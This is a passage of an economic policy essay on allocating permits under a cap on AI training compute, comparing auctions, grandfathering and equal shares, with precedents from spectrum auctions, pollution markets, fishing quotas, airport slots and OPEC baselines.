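Most of the money would go to Americans. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that adults elsewhere, except in China, would get an average of $1,200 a year at first. According to Hamamoto, the authors call this a concession to political reality and not what they consider fair. Under the argument for equal shares per person, an Indian would get as much as an American.

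Plan A also differs from a yearly cap on use. Its permits are for building hardware, so a company that already owns chips apparently wouldn't need permits to keep running them. Existing chips are therefore grandfathered, and only permits for additional chips are auctioned. This hardly matters when compute quadruples every year, because the original chips would make up a quarter of the total after one year and a sixteenth after two. It would matter much more under a cap that requires cuts, like the one on the four developers. Nobody would be adding chips, so nobody would need a permit, and developer A would keep its lead without paying for it.

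One critic, Séb Krier, objects that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state restricts supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that all the profits would go to AI labs and says the plan would reduce lab profits significantly. Any cap that companies want to exceed will create such rents, however the regulator hands out the permits. Krier's objection is therefore a reason to oppose a cap, but if there is going to be one, it's also a reason to auction the permits rather than give them away.

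Growiec and colleagues compare the scheme to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because a company has to buy them before it builds anything. But a government that relies on the revenue might be tempted to set the cap to raise money rather than to limit risk. Suppose it could sell 60 permits at a price of 10 each, or 80 at 9. The looser cap would raise 720 instead of 600, and voters who live on the dividend would have a financial motive to believe that a cap of 80 was safe.

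### Paying to keep a rival out

The auction charges everyone the same price, but an entrant benefits only if it can outbid the incumbents. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, explains why this may be difficult. In their example, a patent would let an entrant compete with a monopolist. Competition usually lowers prices, so the two companies together would earn less than the monopolist earns alone. The monopolist would therefore lose more from competition than the entrant would gain, so it will pay more for the patent, even if it never uses it.

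An incumbent may outbid an entrant for a permit to protect its existing business, even if both would earn the same from using it. Suppose either could earn 10 from the permit, but the incumbent would also lose 5 if the entrant got it and took some of its customers. The incumbent will then bid up to 15. If the price rises gradually, the entrant drops out at 10 and the incumbent wins for slightly more. The government collects about the same amount whoever wins, so it couldn't tell from the revenue that anything had gone wrong.

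Keeping a rival out is harder when there are many permits. Suppose there are three, and the entrant needs only one. To block it, the incumbent has to buy all three at about 10 each. If the first permit would earn the incumbent 10, the second 6 and the third 2, it would spend 30 to earn 18, a net loss of 12. It would be better off buying one permit and accepting the loss of 5 from the rival's entry. With only two permits for sale, it would spend 20 to earn 16, and that net loss of 4 is smaller than the 5 it would lose if the rival entered.

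A compute auction would sell many permits, but a frontier developer would need many of them. If the smallest useful training run takes 20 of the 60 units, the incumbents can block an entrant by buying 41, which leaves only 19. They used 100 last year, so they would probably want at least 41 anyway. But if one of them paid extra to keep the entrant out, A, B and C would all benefit, so each would rather the others paid. An agreement to share the cost would normally break antitrust law.

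Incumbents can also raise money more cheaply than entrants. If an incumbent can raise money at 5 percent a year, it can afford to pay 12.5 for a permit that earns 1 a year for 20 years, while an entrant that has to pay investors 15 percent can afford only 6.3. The incumbent can bid about twice as much even if it has no interest in keeping anyone out. For a one-year permit that earns 11 at the end of the year, the two companies could pay 10.5 and 9.6. Short permits therefore remove most of this advantage, but an entrant still has to pay for the data centre it needs before it can use them.

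Regulators could let entrants pay in instalments, but this went badly in the United States. In 1996, the Federal Communications Commission auctioned mobile licences to smaller companies and let the winners pay over ten years. NextWave won 63 licences for about $4.7 billion, couldn't raise the money and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The government tried to take the licences back, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it had no right to. Much of that spectrum sat idle in the meantime.

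### Limits, reserves and expiry dates

The most direct protection is a limit on how much any company may hold. If no developer could hold more than 20 units, A would lose 5 of the 25 it won in the auction above. The next-highest bids are 6, from B and C, so those 5 units would go to one or both of them. The price for everyone would drop from 10 to 6, and revenue from 600 to 360. Most of the lost revenue is a transfer from the public to the developers. The limit also destroys 30 in value, because 5 units worth 12 each to A go to developers that value them at 6. D and E would get no more compute than before, but they would pay less for it.

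The limit would need to cover affiliated companies and permits that developers buy later, or A could get around it. It would also have to be low, because with a limit of 20 units, A, B and C could still buy the whole cap between them.

If unused permits lapse or return to the regulator, an incumbent can't buy them just to leave them idle, but it can still buy them to keep entrants out. The incumbent that bids 15 in the example expects to earn 10 by using the permit, so it will use it rather than let it lapse. An incumbent with no good use for a permit might run pointless computations to avoid losing it. A better reason to make permits expire is that incumbents would have to outbid entrants again every year.

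Regulators can also reserve part of the cap for new entrants. E would then have to outbid only other entrants, so A's willingness to pay 15 wouldn't matter.

### Britain's mobile auction of 2000

The British government tried this in 2000, when it auctioned the radio spectrum for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. Britain had four mobile networks: Vodafone, BT Cellnet, Orange and One2One. The government originally expected room for only four licences. Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer, the economists who led the auction's design, worried that outsiders wouldn't bother to bid, since each incumbent would be expected to win one. A fifth licence then became possible. The government reserved one of the two largest, Licence A, for a newcomer, and let no bidder win more than one licence.

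Thirteen companies took part, nine of them newcomers. The auction raised about £22.5 billion in 150 rounds over seven weeks. TIW, a Canadian newcomer backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, won Licence A for £4.38 billion, and Hutchison soon took over the licence. Vodafone paid £5.96 billion for the other large licence, which had slightly less spectrum. TIW therefore paid 27 percent less than Vodafone for a comparable licence, but more than the other three incumbents paid for smaller ones.

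Incumbents won all four open licences, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument would predict. This doesn't prove that the incumbents were paying to keep rivals out, because they already had masts, shops and millions of customers, which made a licence worth more to them anyway. Without the reserved licence, there might well have been no new network.

The Netherlands auctioned five licences that July. It had five incumbents and reserved no licence for outsiders. Most of the strong outsiders stayed away or joined an incumbent, and the incumbents won all five licences. The auction raised about €170 per person, compared with about €650 in Britain. Part of the difference is due to timing, since enthusiasm for telecoms shares was fading by the summer. But the comparison still suggests that reserving a licence for outsiders can increase revenue if it attracts more bidders.

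Hutchison launched its network, called 3, in March 2003. The network lost money for years but survived as an independent competitor. In 2016, the European Commission blocked Hutchison's attempt to buy O2, the former BT Cellnet, because it expected the deal to reduce competition and raise prices. In May 2025, 3 merged with Vodafone's British business. By then, the reserved licence had given British customers an additional network for 22 years.

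The newcomer wasn't a small company, though. Hutchison had founded Orange, and had sold its stake only the year before the auction. A reserve in a compute auction could similarly go to a rich technology company new to frontier AI. This would add a competitor but do little for a start-up.

Licence A was also enough for a national network and lasted about two decades. A reserve of 6 units out of 60 would not cover a 20-unit training run, and if permits lasted only a year, the regulator would have to decide how long a developer counted as a newcomer. A newcomer that lost its protection after its first year would have to compete with developer A for permits just after spending its money on a data centre.

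### Who pays, who enters and who objects

Customers would probably pay about the same whether permits were auctioned or given away, since the price of AI services depends on how much compute the cap allows and how much people want it. The choice affects whether developers keep the extra money from higher prices under the cap, which is why free permits can produce windfall profits. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the permits for each prompt cost a tenth of a cent, OpenAI would owe about $900 million a year at auction, but under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme it would get most of those permits free.

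A newcomer has to buy permits under both auctioning and grandfathering, unless some are set aside for newcomers for free. In an auction, it buys them from a government that wants to sell. Under grandfathering, it has to buy them from existing developers, and an incumbent that would bid 15 for a permit to keep the newcomer out has the same reason to refuse to sell one for 10.

Nearly every existing developer has a reason to object to an auction. A would pay 250 for fewer units than it would have received free. Even D might prefer grandfathering, which would give it 3 free permits worth 30, and if trade were allowed, it could buy the other 7 it wanted. The companies that would gain most from an auction may not exist yet, so they can't lobby for one. A dividend would help build support for an auction by giving the public a visible stake in selling the permits.

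Regulators could reduce the opposition by returning the revenue to the developers. The US programme to reduce acid rain did this on a small scale from the 1990s. The Environmental Protection Agency withheld about 2.8 percent of the permits each year, auctioned them so that new power plants could be sure some were for sale, and passed the proceeds to the plants from which it had withheld them. If regulators did this with the whole compute cap and shared out the 600 in revenue according to past use, A would pay 250 and get 300 back, D would pay 100 and get 30 back, and E would pay 50 and get nothing back. The public would lose the revenue, and regulators would again need a baseline. But the baseline would determine only who received the money, and E could still buy its 5 units.

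## Whether the first allocation fixes unequal shares in place

Many economists think that if developers can buy and sell permits freely, the initial allocation affects how much money each developer has but not how much compute it ends up using. They think this is true of almost any allocation rule, not only of auctions whose revenue regulators return. Grandfathering, for example, would make the largest developers richer, but they would use no more compute than under equal shares.

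### How trade can undo the first allocation

The economist Ronald Coase set out the idea in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, each steer he adds increases what he owes. If it doesn't, the neighbour will offer him up to the same amount to keep one steer fewer, and he gives up that money if he keeps the steer. If the two can bargain at no cost, the herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the law determines only who pays whom. In 1972, David Montgomery proved a similar result for markets in pollution permits.

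The same logic appears in the model that Bornstein and Bedi built for AI companies. A company in the model wants to reduce its prediction error, 1/xᵏ, where x is the compute it uses. It pays a running cost of a per unit of compute and can buy or sell permits at a price of b. If it receives F permits free, its best choice is

compute used = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

permits sold = F − compute used

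where a negative number of permits sold means that it buys some. The first formula doesn't contain F. Using a permit costs the company b even if it got the permit free, because it could have sold it. F appears only in the second formula, and so in the company's profit, which rises by b with every free permit.

In this model, companies with the same costs all use the same amount of compute. We can fit it to the four developers by giving each one's error a weight that reflects how many customers it has, so that without a cap they use 50, 30, 15 and 5 units. To keep the arithmetic simple, let k be 1 and the running cost 9 per unit. A permit price of 16 then brings total use down to the cap of 60, and the developers use the amounts in the second column however many permits each first received.

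| Developer | Final use | Permit trade after grandfathering | Permit trade after equal shares | Payment in an auction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | none | pays 240 | 480 |
| B | 18 | none | pays 48 | 288 |
| C | 9 | none | receives 96 | 144 |
| D | 3 | none | receives 192 | 48 |

The final amounts match the grandfathered shares only because all four developers cut back by the same percentage when compute becomes more expensive. If D's customers were willing to pay more than A's, D would end up with more than 3 units.

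Equal shares will not shrink A's lead if developers can trade permits. They cost A 240 a year and give D an income of 192, but D sells 12 of its 15 permits and remains a small developer. To reduce A's share of the compute, regulators would have to forbid trade or limit how many permits one company may hold.

Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this result the independence property. They explain that politicians like it because a legislature can win support for a cap by giving permits to various interests, without weakening the cap or raising the total cost of meeting it.

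### When the starting point still matters

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, each company can trade as many permits as it likes without moving the price, and nothing makes total purchases equal total sales. These assumptions are reasonable for one small company among hundreds, but A uses half of all the compute.

Under equal shares, A would need to buy 15 permits to use 30 units of compute. If it buys only about 11, the price falls from 16 to about 11, and A pays 120 instead of 240. It ends up with 26 units instead of 30, but it values the money saved more than the lost compute. The first allocation now affects final use, since A would have used 30 units if it had received 30 permits. Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that a dominant company distorts a permit market unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it would hold after trading in a competitive market. If it starts with too many, it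 holds some back to keep the price up. This is a point in favour of grandfathering, because it leaves A with little reason to trade.

Trading costs also make final use depend on the first allocation. In the Los Angeles market for air-pollution permits, brokers at first charged $150 per trade plus 3.5 percent of its value (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*). Suppose trading a compute permit costs the buyer and the seller 1 each. At a market price of 16, D pays 17 to buy a permit but receives only 15 for selling one. It would use 3.06 units if it started with permits to spare and 2.94 if it had to buy them. The effect is small here, but a fixed cost, such as learning how the market works, would burden a small company more than a large one.

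The result changes again if regulators base future allocations on current use. Suppose every unit a developer uses this year earns it half a free permit next year, and regulators auction the rest of the cap. A permit priced at 16 then has a net cost of only 8, so every developer wants more compute. Because the cap is fixed, the permit price must double to 32 to bring total use back to 60. The four developers still end up with the same compute if they all earn credit at the same rate. But a newcomer needs twice as much cash in its first year, before it has earned any free permits.

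### Two tests in pollution markets

The Los Angeles market, called RECLAIM, began in 1994 and covered nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Regulators gave 392 facilities, including factories and power plants, free permits for years ahead, based on their past emissions and how much they could cut. In an early study, *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) found that facilities with more permits emitted more, especially where trading costs were high.

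That finding didn't prove that the permits caused the emissions. Regulators had given more permits to facilities they expected to have trouble cutting emissions, and those facilities would presumably have emitted more anyway. Four years later, the two economists found a way to avoid this problem. To prevent a rush of last-minute trading, regulators had randomly assigned facilities to two groups, one whose allocation dropped every January and one whose allocation dropped every July. From January to June, the July group still had last year's larger allocation, about 13 percent more permits on average. If permits affected emissions, the July group should have emitted more in those months.

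Fowlie and Perloff found no significant evidence that firms' initial permit allocations affected their emissions. When they ignored the random assignment, 10 percent more permits was associated with 4 to 5 percent higher emissions. When they used it, 10 percent more permits was associated with about 1 to 4 percent lower emissions, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. J-PAL's summary of the version published in 2013, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, warns that the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

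The test is also limited because random assignment changed when a facility's allocation fell but not how many permits it received in total. Fowlie and Perloff say they can't tell whether the total affected long-run decisions or whether an unequal allocation made it easier to exploit market power. These are the most important questions for compute, because the worry is that A will stay ahead for years.

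Evidence on longer-lasting changes comes from the European carbon market. Most power producers there lost their free permits in 2013 and had to buy them, but producers in eight poorer or less connected countries still received many free. Zaklan (2021), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared the two groups from 2009 to 2017. In the raw data, the producers that lost their permits cut emissions by about 9 to 13 percent relative to the others, but the two groups' emissions trends already differed before 2013. After Zaklan matched similar firms, the estimated cut was 5 to 8 percent and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

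The estimated effect varied with the size of the emitter. Among 203 larger emitters, the estimated cut in emissions was 4 to 6 percent, again not significant, and these firms made up for the lost permits by buying more. Among 62 small emitters, the estimated cut was 14 to 19 percent, and they did not buy significantly more permits. Zaklan (2023), the published version, calls the evidence on small emitters suggestive. Small emitters may have found trading too costly, or they may have treated a shortage of permits as a reason to cut emissions even when buying permits was cheaper. Zaklan cites an earlier study of Belgian industrial firms that invested more in cutting emissions when they were short of permits than when they had a surplus.

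The small emitters produced less than 1 percent of the sector's emissions, so their behaviour hardly affected the cost of cutting carbon. The behaviour of small developers would matter more under a compute limit, because the point of studying them is to see whether they can become large. If D behaved like a small power company, it would shrink when it received fewer permits, even if buying more would be profitable. But a serious AI developer already negotiates very large contracts for chips and electricity, so brokers' fees would probably not deter it from buying permits.

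### Windfall profits from free permits

Even if free permits don't affect use, they can transfer a lot of money. A power company that receives a permit free can sell it, so it generates electricity only if the price covers the permit's market value. In the early years of the EU market, power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 percent of permit costs to their customers, even though they had received the permits free.

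In a study for the environmental group WWF, Point Carbon (2008) projected that power companies in five countries would gain between €23 billion and €71 billion from 2008 to 2012, assuming a carbon price of €21 to €32 per tonne. The price fell well below that range after the financial crisis, so the actual gains were probably smaller.

Other industries profited too. According to Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), companies made up to €50 billion from the EU carbon market between 2008 and 2019. Iron and steel gained about €16.1 billion, refineries €11.3 billion and cement €10.3 billion. Refineries profited even though they received fewer permits than they needed. They spent about €1.8 billion on the missing permits but earned about €12.5 billion from higher fuel prices.

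A company can make this kind of profit without deliberately raising its prices. CE Delft (2021), a Dutch consultancy, explains that the least efficient producers must buy extra permits, and their costs push up the market price for everyone. Estimates of the profit are uncertain because nobody can observe what steel would have cost without a carbon market. CE Delft's earlier study, *Does the energy intensive industry obtain windfall profits through the EU ETS*, put the gain for refineries and iron and steel at €14 billion between 2005 and 2008, but only if they passed on the full carbon cost of every product. It found that companies passed on a third of that cost for polystyrene.

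In the compute example, grandfathering gives A permits worth 480 a year and D permits worth 48. Both could pass the permit price on to their customers if the cap covered all their competitors. If developers outside the cap could serve the same customers, prices would rise less and the windfall would be smaller.

### Fishing rights in Iceland

Iceland introduced its fishing quota system in 1984, when cod stocks were under pressure. The government based each boat's share of the permitted catch on its catch over the previous three years. A 1990 law made the shares indefinite and freely tradable. Many of the original holders have since sold their shares, and fishing has moved to other companies, as the independence property would predict. But newcomers have to buy the shares that the first holders got free.

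Iceland's Supreme Court judged its fishing quota system discriminatory and unconstitutional in 1998 but took the opposite view in 2000, according to Gylfason's *From Natural Resources to Human Rights*. Two fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson, then challenged the system by fishing without a quota after the authorities refused them one. The Supreme Court convicted them and upheld the law, according to InforMEA's *Fagrimuli case*, so they took their complaint to the United Nations.

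In October 2007, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had violated the ban on discrimination in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee accepted that shares based on past catches may have been reasonable as a temporary measure, but objected that the 1990 law had turned a right to use public property into private property. Holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices instead of returning them to the state for fair reallocation. *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications* (2008) records that the Committee told Iceland to compensate the two men who brought the complaint and review its fisheries system.

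The finding wasn't binding. IceNews reported that the fisheries minister was considering it seriously, but in 2008 the government declined to pay compensation and offered only a long-term review. From 2009, it let small boats without quotas catch limited amounts in summer, but it kept the system of tradable shares. A commentator quoted by Inter Press Service thought the Committee's opinion might eventually affect other quotas, including those for greenhouse gas emissions.

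The opinion would be hard to extend to AI developers, because only individuals can bring complaints under the covenant, but the Committee's distinction is still useful. Grandfathering permits for five years and then taking them back gives incumbents time to adjust. If developers instead receive permanent percentages of the cap, they can sell them decades after they have stopped building models. At an interest rate of 5 percent, A's permits, worth 480 a year, would be worth 9,600 as a permanent share.

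### Airport slots

At the busiest airports, airlines need slots, which are permissions to take off or land at a particular time. Under European rules, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 percent of the time can keep it for the same season the following year. If it falls short, the slots go into a pool, and the airport's coordinator offers half of them to new entrants. A large airline can therefore hold its position year after year if it keeps using its slots.

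The entrants' half amounts to few slots at a full airport, where the pool is nearly empty because incumbents rarely give up valuable slots and there is little room to create new ones. British Airways still holds about half of the slots at London Heathrow. Airlines that want to start flying there usually have to buy or lease slots, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair in 2016.

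How much compute a reserve gives newcomers depends on how regulators fill it. Suppose the cap is 60 units. If regulators set aside 10 percent before dividing the rest, newcomers have 6 units to share. If regulators instead allocate all 60 units to incumbents and offer newcomers half of whatever goes unused, newcomers get 1 unit when incumbents use 58.

The 80 percent rule also encourages waste. Lufthansa said in late 2021, when Covid had reduced demand, that it would have to operate about 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the threshold. A developer could keep a permit much more cheaply by running pointless computations, and an inspector would have more trouble spotting those than an empty aeroplane.

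Getting airport slots isn't always enough for a newcomer to succeed. When the owner of British Airways bought a competitor, bmi, in 2012, the European Commission made it give up several slots at Heathrow. Virgin Atlantic won most of them and launched a domestic airline called Little Red in 2013, which attracted too few passengers and closed in 2015. Similarly, a compute permit would not help a developer that couldn't find customers.

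### Trading with a competitor

A steelworks that sells a carbon permit to a power plant doesn't lose customers to it. Almost three-quarters of the facilities in the Los Angeles market were manufacturers, from many industries, so a seller rarely helped a direct competitor. A compute cap would have far fewer participants, and most of them would compete with each other.

An incumbent that would outbid a newcomer at an auction may also refuse to sell it a permit. Suppose incumbent A would earn 16 from using its last permit, newcomer D offers 20 for it, and the permit would help D take business worth 6 from A. If D can't buy a permit elsewhere, selling leaves A worse off by 2. But A loses the 6 whoever sells to D, so if another company, B, has a spare permit and wouldn't lose much to D, B will sell and A will gain nothing by refusing. Refusal to sell is therefore a serious danger when one company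 holds most of the spare permits or when the incumbents coordinate.

Some Californian electricity generators bought pollution permits to push up the price of electricity in 2000 and 2001, according to research that Fowlie and Perloff cite. Regulators then removed the generators from the permit market. Fowlie and Perloff left 27 generators out of their main test, though their findings were much the same when they included them. The standard evidence that outcomes don't depend on the first allocation therefore comes mainly from companies that had little chance to manipulate prices.

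Incumbents may refuse to sell permits to newcomers. Regulators could make this harder by requiring incumbents to sell some of their permits through an open auction each year, as the acid rain programme did. The auction would need to be substantial. If a useful training run takes 20 units and the auction offers 2, a newcomer still depends on its rivals for the rest.

### Leads that grow

The value of compute to a developer may depend on how much it had before. A developer that uses more compute for research may find better algorithms, and its models may attract more customers and help its staff do further research. A power plant, by contrast, doesn't become better at generating electricity next year by burning more coal this year. The independence property assumes that the first allocation doesn't affect these values, so it may not hold for compute.

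Suppose A and D start with permits for 30 and 3 units of compute. A's larger research programme doubles the efficiency of its algorithms every year, while D's algorithms become 50% more efficient each year. After three years, A can do eight times as much with its permits and D about 3.4 times as much. A's advantage over D has grown from 10 times to about 24 times, although each still holds the same number of permits. But if D can copy A's methods a year later, A's advantage levels off at 20 times.

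Trade wouldn't necessarily correct this. If A gets more out of each unit of compute every year, it can afford to pay more for permits every year, so A may accumulate permits even if the shares start equal. If D expected to catch up, it could in theory borrow to outbid A today, but in practice D would pay more than A to borrow.

The money from free permits would help A here, because when outside money is expensive, a company with its own cash can buy chips and hire researchers that its competitors can't afford. If capital were equally cheap for everyone, the windfall wouldn't change which investments were worth making, and A would make the profitable ones and pay the rest of the money to its shareholders. Compared with an auction, grandfathering leaves A 480 richer each year. At the market price, that would be enough to buy every permit the other three developers hold, although the price would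 rise if A tried.

Equal shares would give some of that advantage to D. Bornstein and Bedi argue similarly that under their scheme, small, efficient companies could sell spare permits to support themselves while they build up their business. D could use its 192 a year to pay for researchers, or save it for a larger training run later. It would be selling permits it needs to grow, but it could at least choose when to stop selling them.

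### Catching up with less compute

The strongest evidence against permanent dominance is that better algorithms can partly replace compute. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best American chips because of export controls. Bornstein and Bedi, writing in January 2026, credit it with matching frontier models at a fraction of their training and running costs. One of its methods, mixture of experts, uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Another compresses the information the model keeps in memory while it works.

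DeepSeek's success suggests that a tight allocation can encourage a developer to use compute better. It also shows that a head start in hardware isn't decisive. But matching the best models once is easier than keeping up with them, and DeepSeek had a wealthy parent company and a substantial number of chips. A start-up with D's 3 units would need to be ten times as efficient as A to match A's 30.

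Large developers can also copy small ones. Bornstein and Bedi themselves complain that when academics or small companies publish a good idea, the industry leaders adopt it at a larger scale. They also report that Google cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30, so companies with plenty of compute improve their efficiency too. If everyone can use a new algorithm within months, each permit can do more, but A stays ten times ahead of D. Small developers gain on large ones only when they find better methods and keep them secret for a while, or when extra compute brings diminishing returns.

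Renting chips helps with a different problem, which is raising the money to buy them before a developer has any customers. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $3.6 billion to buy, just to answer its users' questions. Some leading developers already depend on partners for much of their computing power, as Anthropic does on Amazon at New Carlisle.

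A cap would probably make renting even easier. The four developers have enough chips for 100 units of compute but would be allowed to use only 60, so the owners of the idle chips would have a strong incentive to rent them out cheaply. A newcomer would then mainly lack permits. If regulators gave the permits to whoever owned the chips, a small developer that rented chips would have to get its permits from the same company, which might also be its largest competitor.

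## Whether a historical baseline can be measured and protected from gaming

In every grandfathering example so far, a developer's past use was given as a known figure. In practice, regulators would have to choose a baseline period and decide what to include, and developers that expected a cap could increase their recorded use in time for it to count.

### The choice of year

Suppose developer P uses 80 units of compute in the first year and doubles its use every year, while Q starts at 20 units and increases its use fivefold every year. P uses 160 units in the second year and 320 in the third, and Q uses 100 and then 500. P's share of the total falls from 80 percent to 62 percent and then to 39 percent. If regulators divide a cap of 60 units in proportion to past use, P gets 48 units with the first year as the baseline and 23 with the third.

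Real growth rates seem closer together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If P's compute tripled every year and Q's quadrupled, P's share would fall from 80 percent to 75 percent after one year and 69 percent after two. Moving the baseline by a year would then change P's allocation by 3 to 3.5 units out of 60, still at least as much as developer D's whole share under grandfathering.

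Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Some companies are growing much faster. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, so its share could depend on which quarter is used as the baseline.

The choice of measure can affect developers' shares as much as the choice of year. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9, which would give Anthropic 42 percent of the two companies' total. But Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill for 2025 was a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which would give it a share of about 29 percent. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end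 of the year. A developer that expands late in the year gets full credit for the new capacity if shares are based on capacity on 31 December, but little credit if they are based on the whole year's spending.

Grandfathering favours companies that were large in the base year. If that year is early, they may not be the largest when the cap begins. By the third year Q is bigger than P, but a first-year baseline would give Q only a fifth of the permits.

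### The rush to build a record

If developers know that this year's use will determine their shares, they have a reason to use more. If the four developers that used 50, 30, 15 and 5 units share a cap of 60, one more unit of recorded use would earn D an extra 0.56 permits a year and A an extra 0.30. Each recorded unit brings 0.6 permits, but adding to the total slightly lowers that rate for every unit, and A loses the most because it has the most units.

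In the earlier trading example, a unit of compute cost 9 to run and the permit price was 16. At those prices, an extra unit would cost D 9 once and bring it permits worth about 9 every year. D should therefore expand if it expects its share to last more than a year, even if the extra compute produces nothing useful. If all four developers expand by the same percentage, their shares stay the same, and the only result is more training just before the cap, which is meant to slow training.

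Fishers call the same behaviour "fishing for history". American fishery councils often respond by announcing a control date, a warning that catches after that day may not count towards a quota. Alaska's halibut fishery introduced individual quotas in 1995, with shares based on a boat's best five years between 1984 and 1990. Only people who had fished between 1988 and 1990 qualified. Some who lost out sued, and in 1996 a federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*. The court accepted that counting later catches would have encouraged speculative fishing, but said that such a long gap stretched the limits of what was reasonable. The case is good evidence that regulators take speculative fishing seriously, but it doesn't show how much extra fishing there would have been.

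### How oil producers responded to their quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits its members' production to support the price of oil. In the 1980s, a member's quota depended partly on its reserves, the oil it could still extract. Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, reported in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005) that Kuwait added 26 billion barrels to its official reserves in 1984, the United Arab Emirates added 64 billion and Iran 34 billion in 1986, Iraq added 28 billion in 1987, and Saudi Arabia added 85 billion in 1988.

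The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2008* attributes the large revisions to reported oil reserves in 1986 and 1987 to quota negotiations and says they had little to do with new discoveries. Some of the increase may have been genuine, because the foreign companies that had run the fields earlier tended to estimate cautiously. But the later figures are hard to believe. Kuwait reported reserves of exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped 7.8 billion barrels over that period.

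Members also tried to earn larger quotas by producing more. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Kuwait and the Emirates were exceeding their quotas partly to support their demands for bigger ones. In May 2024, the Emirates announced that they had raised their capacity to 4.85 million barrels a day, almost 2 million above their production target. Shafaq News' *Iraq caught in OPEC+ tug-of-war as production capacity debate heats up* notes that the Emirates had long lobbied to produce more. A baseline can therefore encourage real expansion as well as false reports, and an auditor can catch only the false reports.

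OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, has tried to settle its quotas with an outside review. In November 2025, it agreed to set each member's 2027 baseline according to its maximum sustainable capacity, which Enterprise describes as the output a country can bring online within 90 days and keep up for a year. Each member's quota would be the same percentage of its capacity. The group plans to repeat the assessment every year, so members will always have a reason to add capacity before the next one.

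An American consultancy assessed most OPEC+ members but not Iran, Russia or Venezuela, which are under sanctions. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reported that Iran's baseline would depend on its output from August to October 2026, so Iran knew eight months in advance which months would count.

Iraq and Kazakhstan both think the assessments of their capacity are too low, according to Business Today's *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review*. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, while Iraq claims it can reach 5.2 million. Iraq reported producing almost 4.9 million barrels a day in October 2026, but the outside sources that OPEC uses to check its members estimated 4.49 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*.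 The war in the Gulf has made capacity even harder to judge. Jorge Leon, an analyst quoted in Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, points out that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary.

As of early December 2026, the new baselines are not settled. On 29 November, the group endorsed the assessments as a reference but gave members until the end of March to discuss them further with the consultants. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports that the group will decide on production levels on 6 June 2027, or sooner if the market permits.

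The next day, an Iraqi deputy prime minister said Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, more than the capacity it claims. Gulf News' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership after Saudi Arabia rejects higher oil quota* relayed a Reuters report that Iraq might suspend its membership or leave. Iraq's oil ministry denied this, according to Outlook India's *Iraq Denies OPEC Exit Plan Amid Saudi Arabia Quota Dispute*. The Emirates, however, had already left in May after years of seeking a higher quota.

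Chips should be easier to count than oil underground, so a compute auditor would start with better evidence. But even a perfect audit would not protect a treaty among states from threats like Iraq's.

### Dividing permits for refrigerants

The United States is now using past market shares to divide a shrinking cap on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and buildings but also strongly warm the climate. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires an 85 percent cut in their production and consumption by 2036. Congress set the national total by a formula based mainly on HFC use from 2011 to 2013, and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to divide it among companies. The EPA chose a longer period for this, 2011 to 2019:

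share = permits available × (company's average over its three highest years ÷ the sum of all companies' averages)

A company that had to close a factory for a year loses nothing under this formula, because its bad years don't count. A company in decline also gets full credit for its best years. To stop defunct companies from claiming permits, the EPA generally required companies to still be active in 2020.

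Companies with no record had to rely on a set-aside of less than 3 percent of the first year's consumption permits, which they shared with some specialised users and with importers the EPA had previously missed. The EPA excluded applicants with ownership or family ties to existing permit holders, who could otherwise have used a new company to claim a second share.

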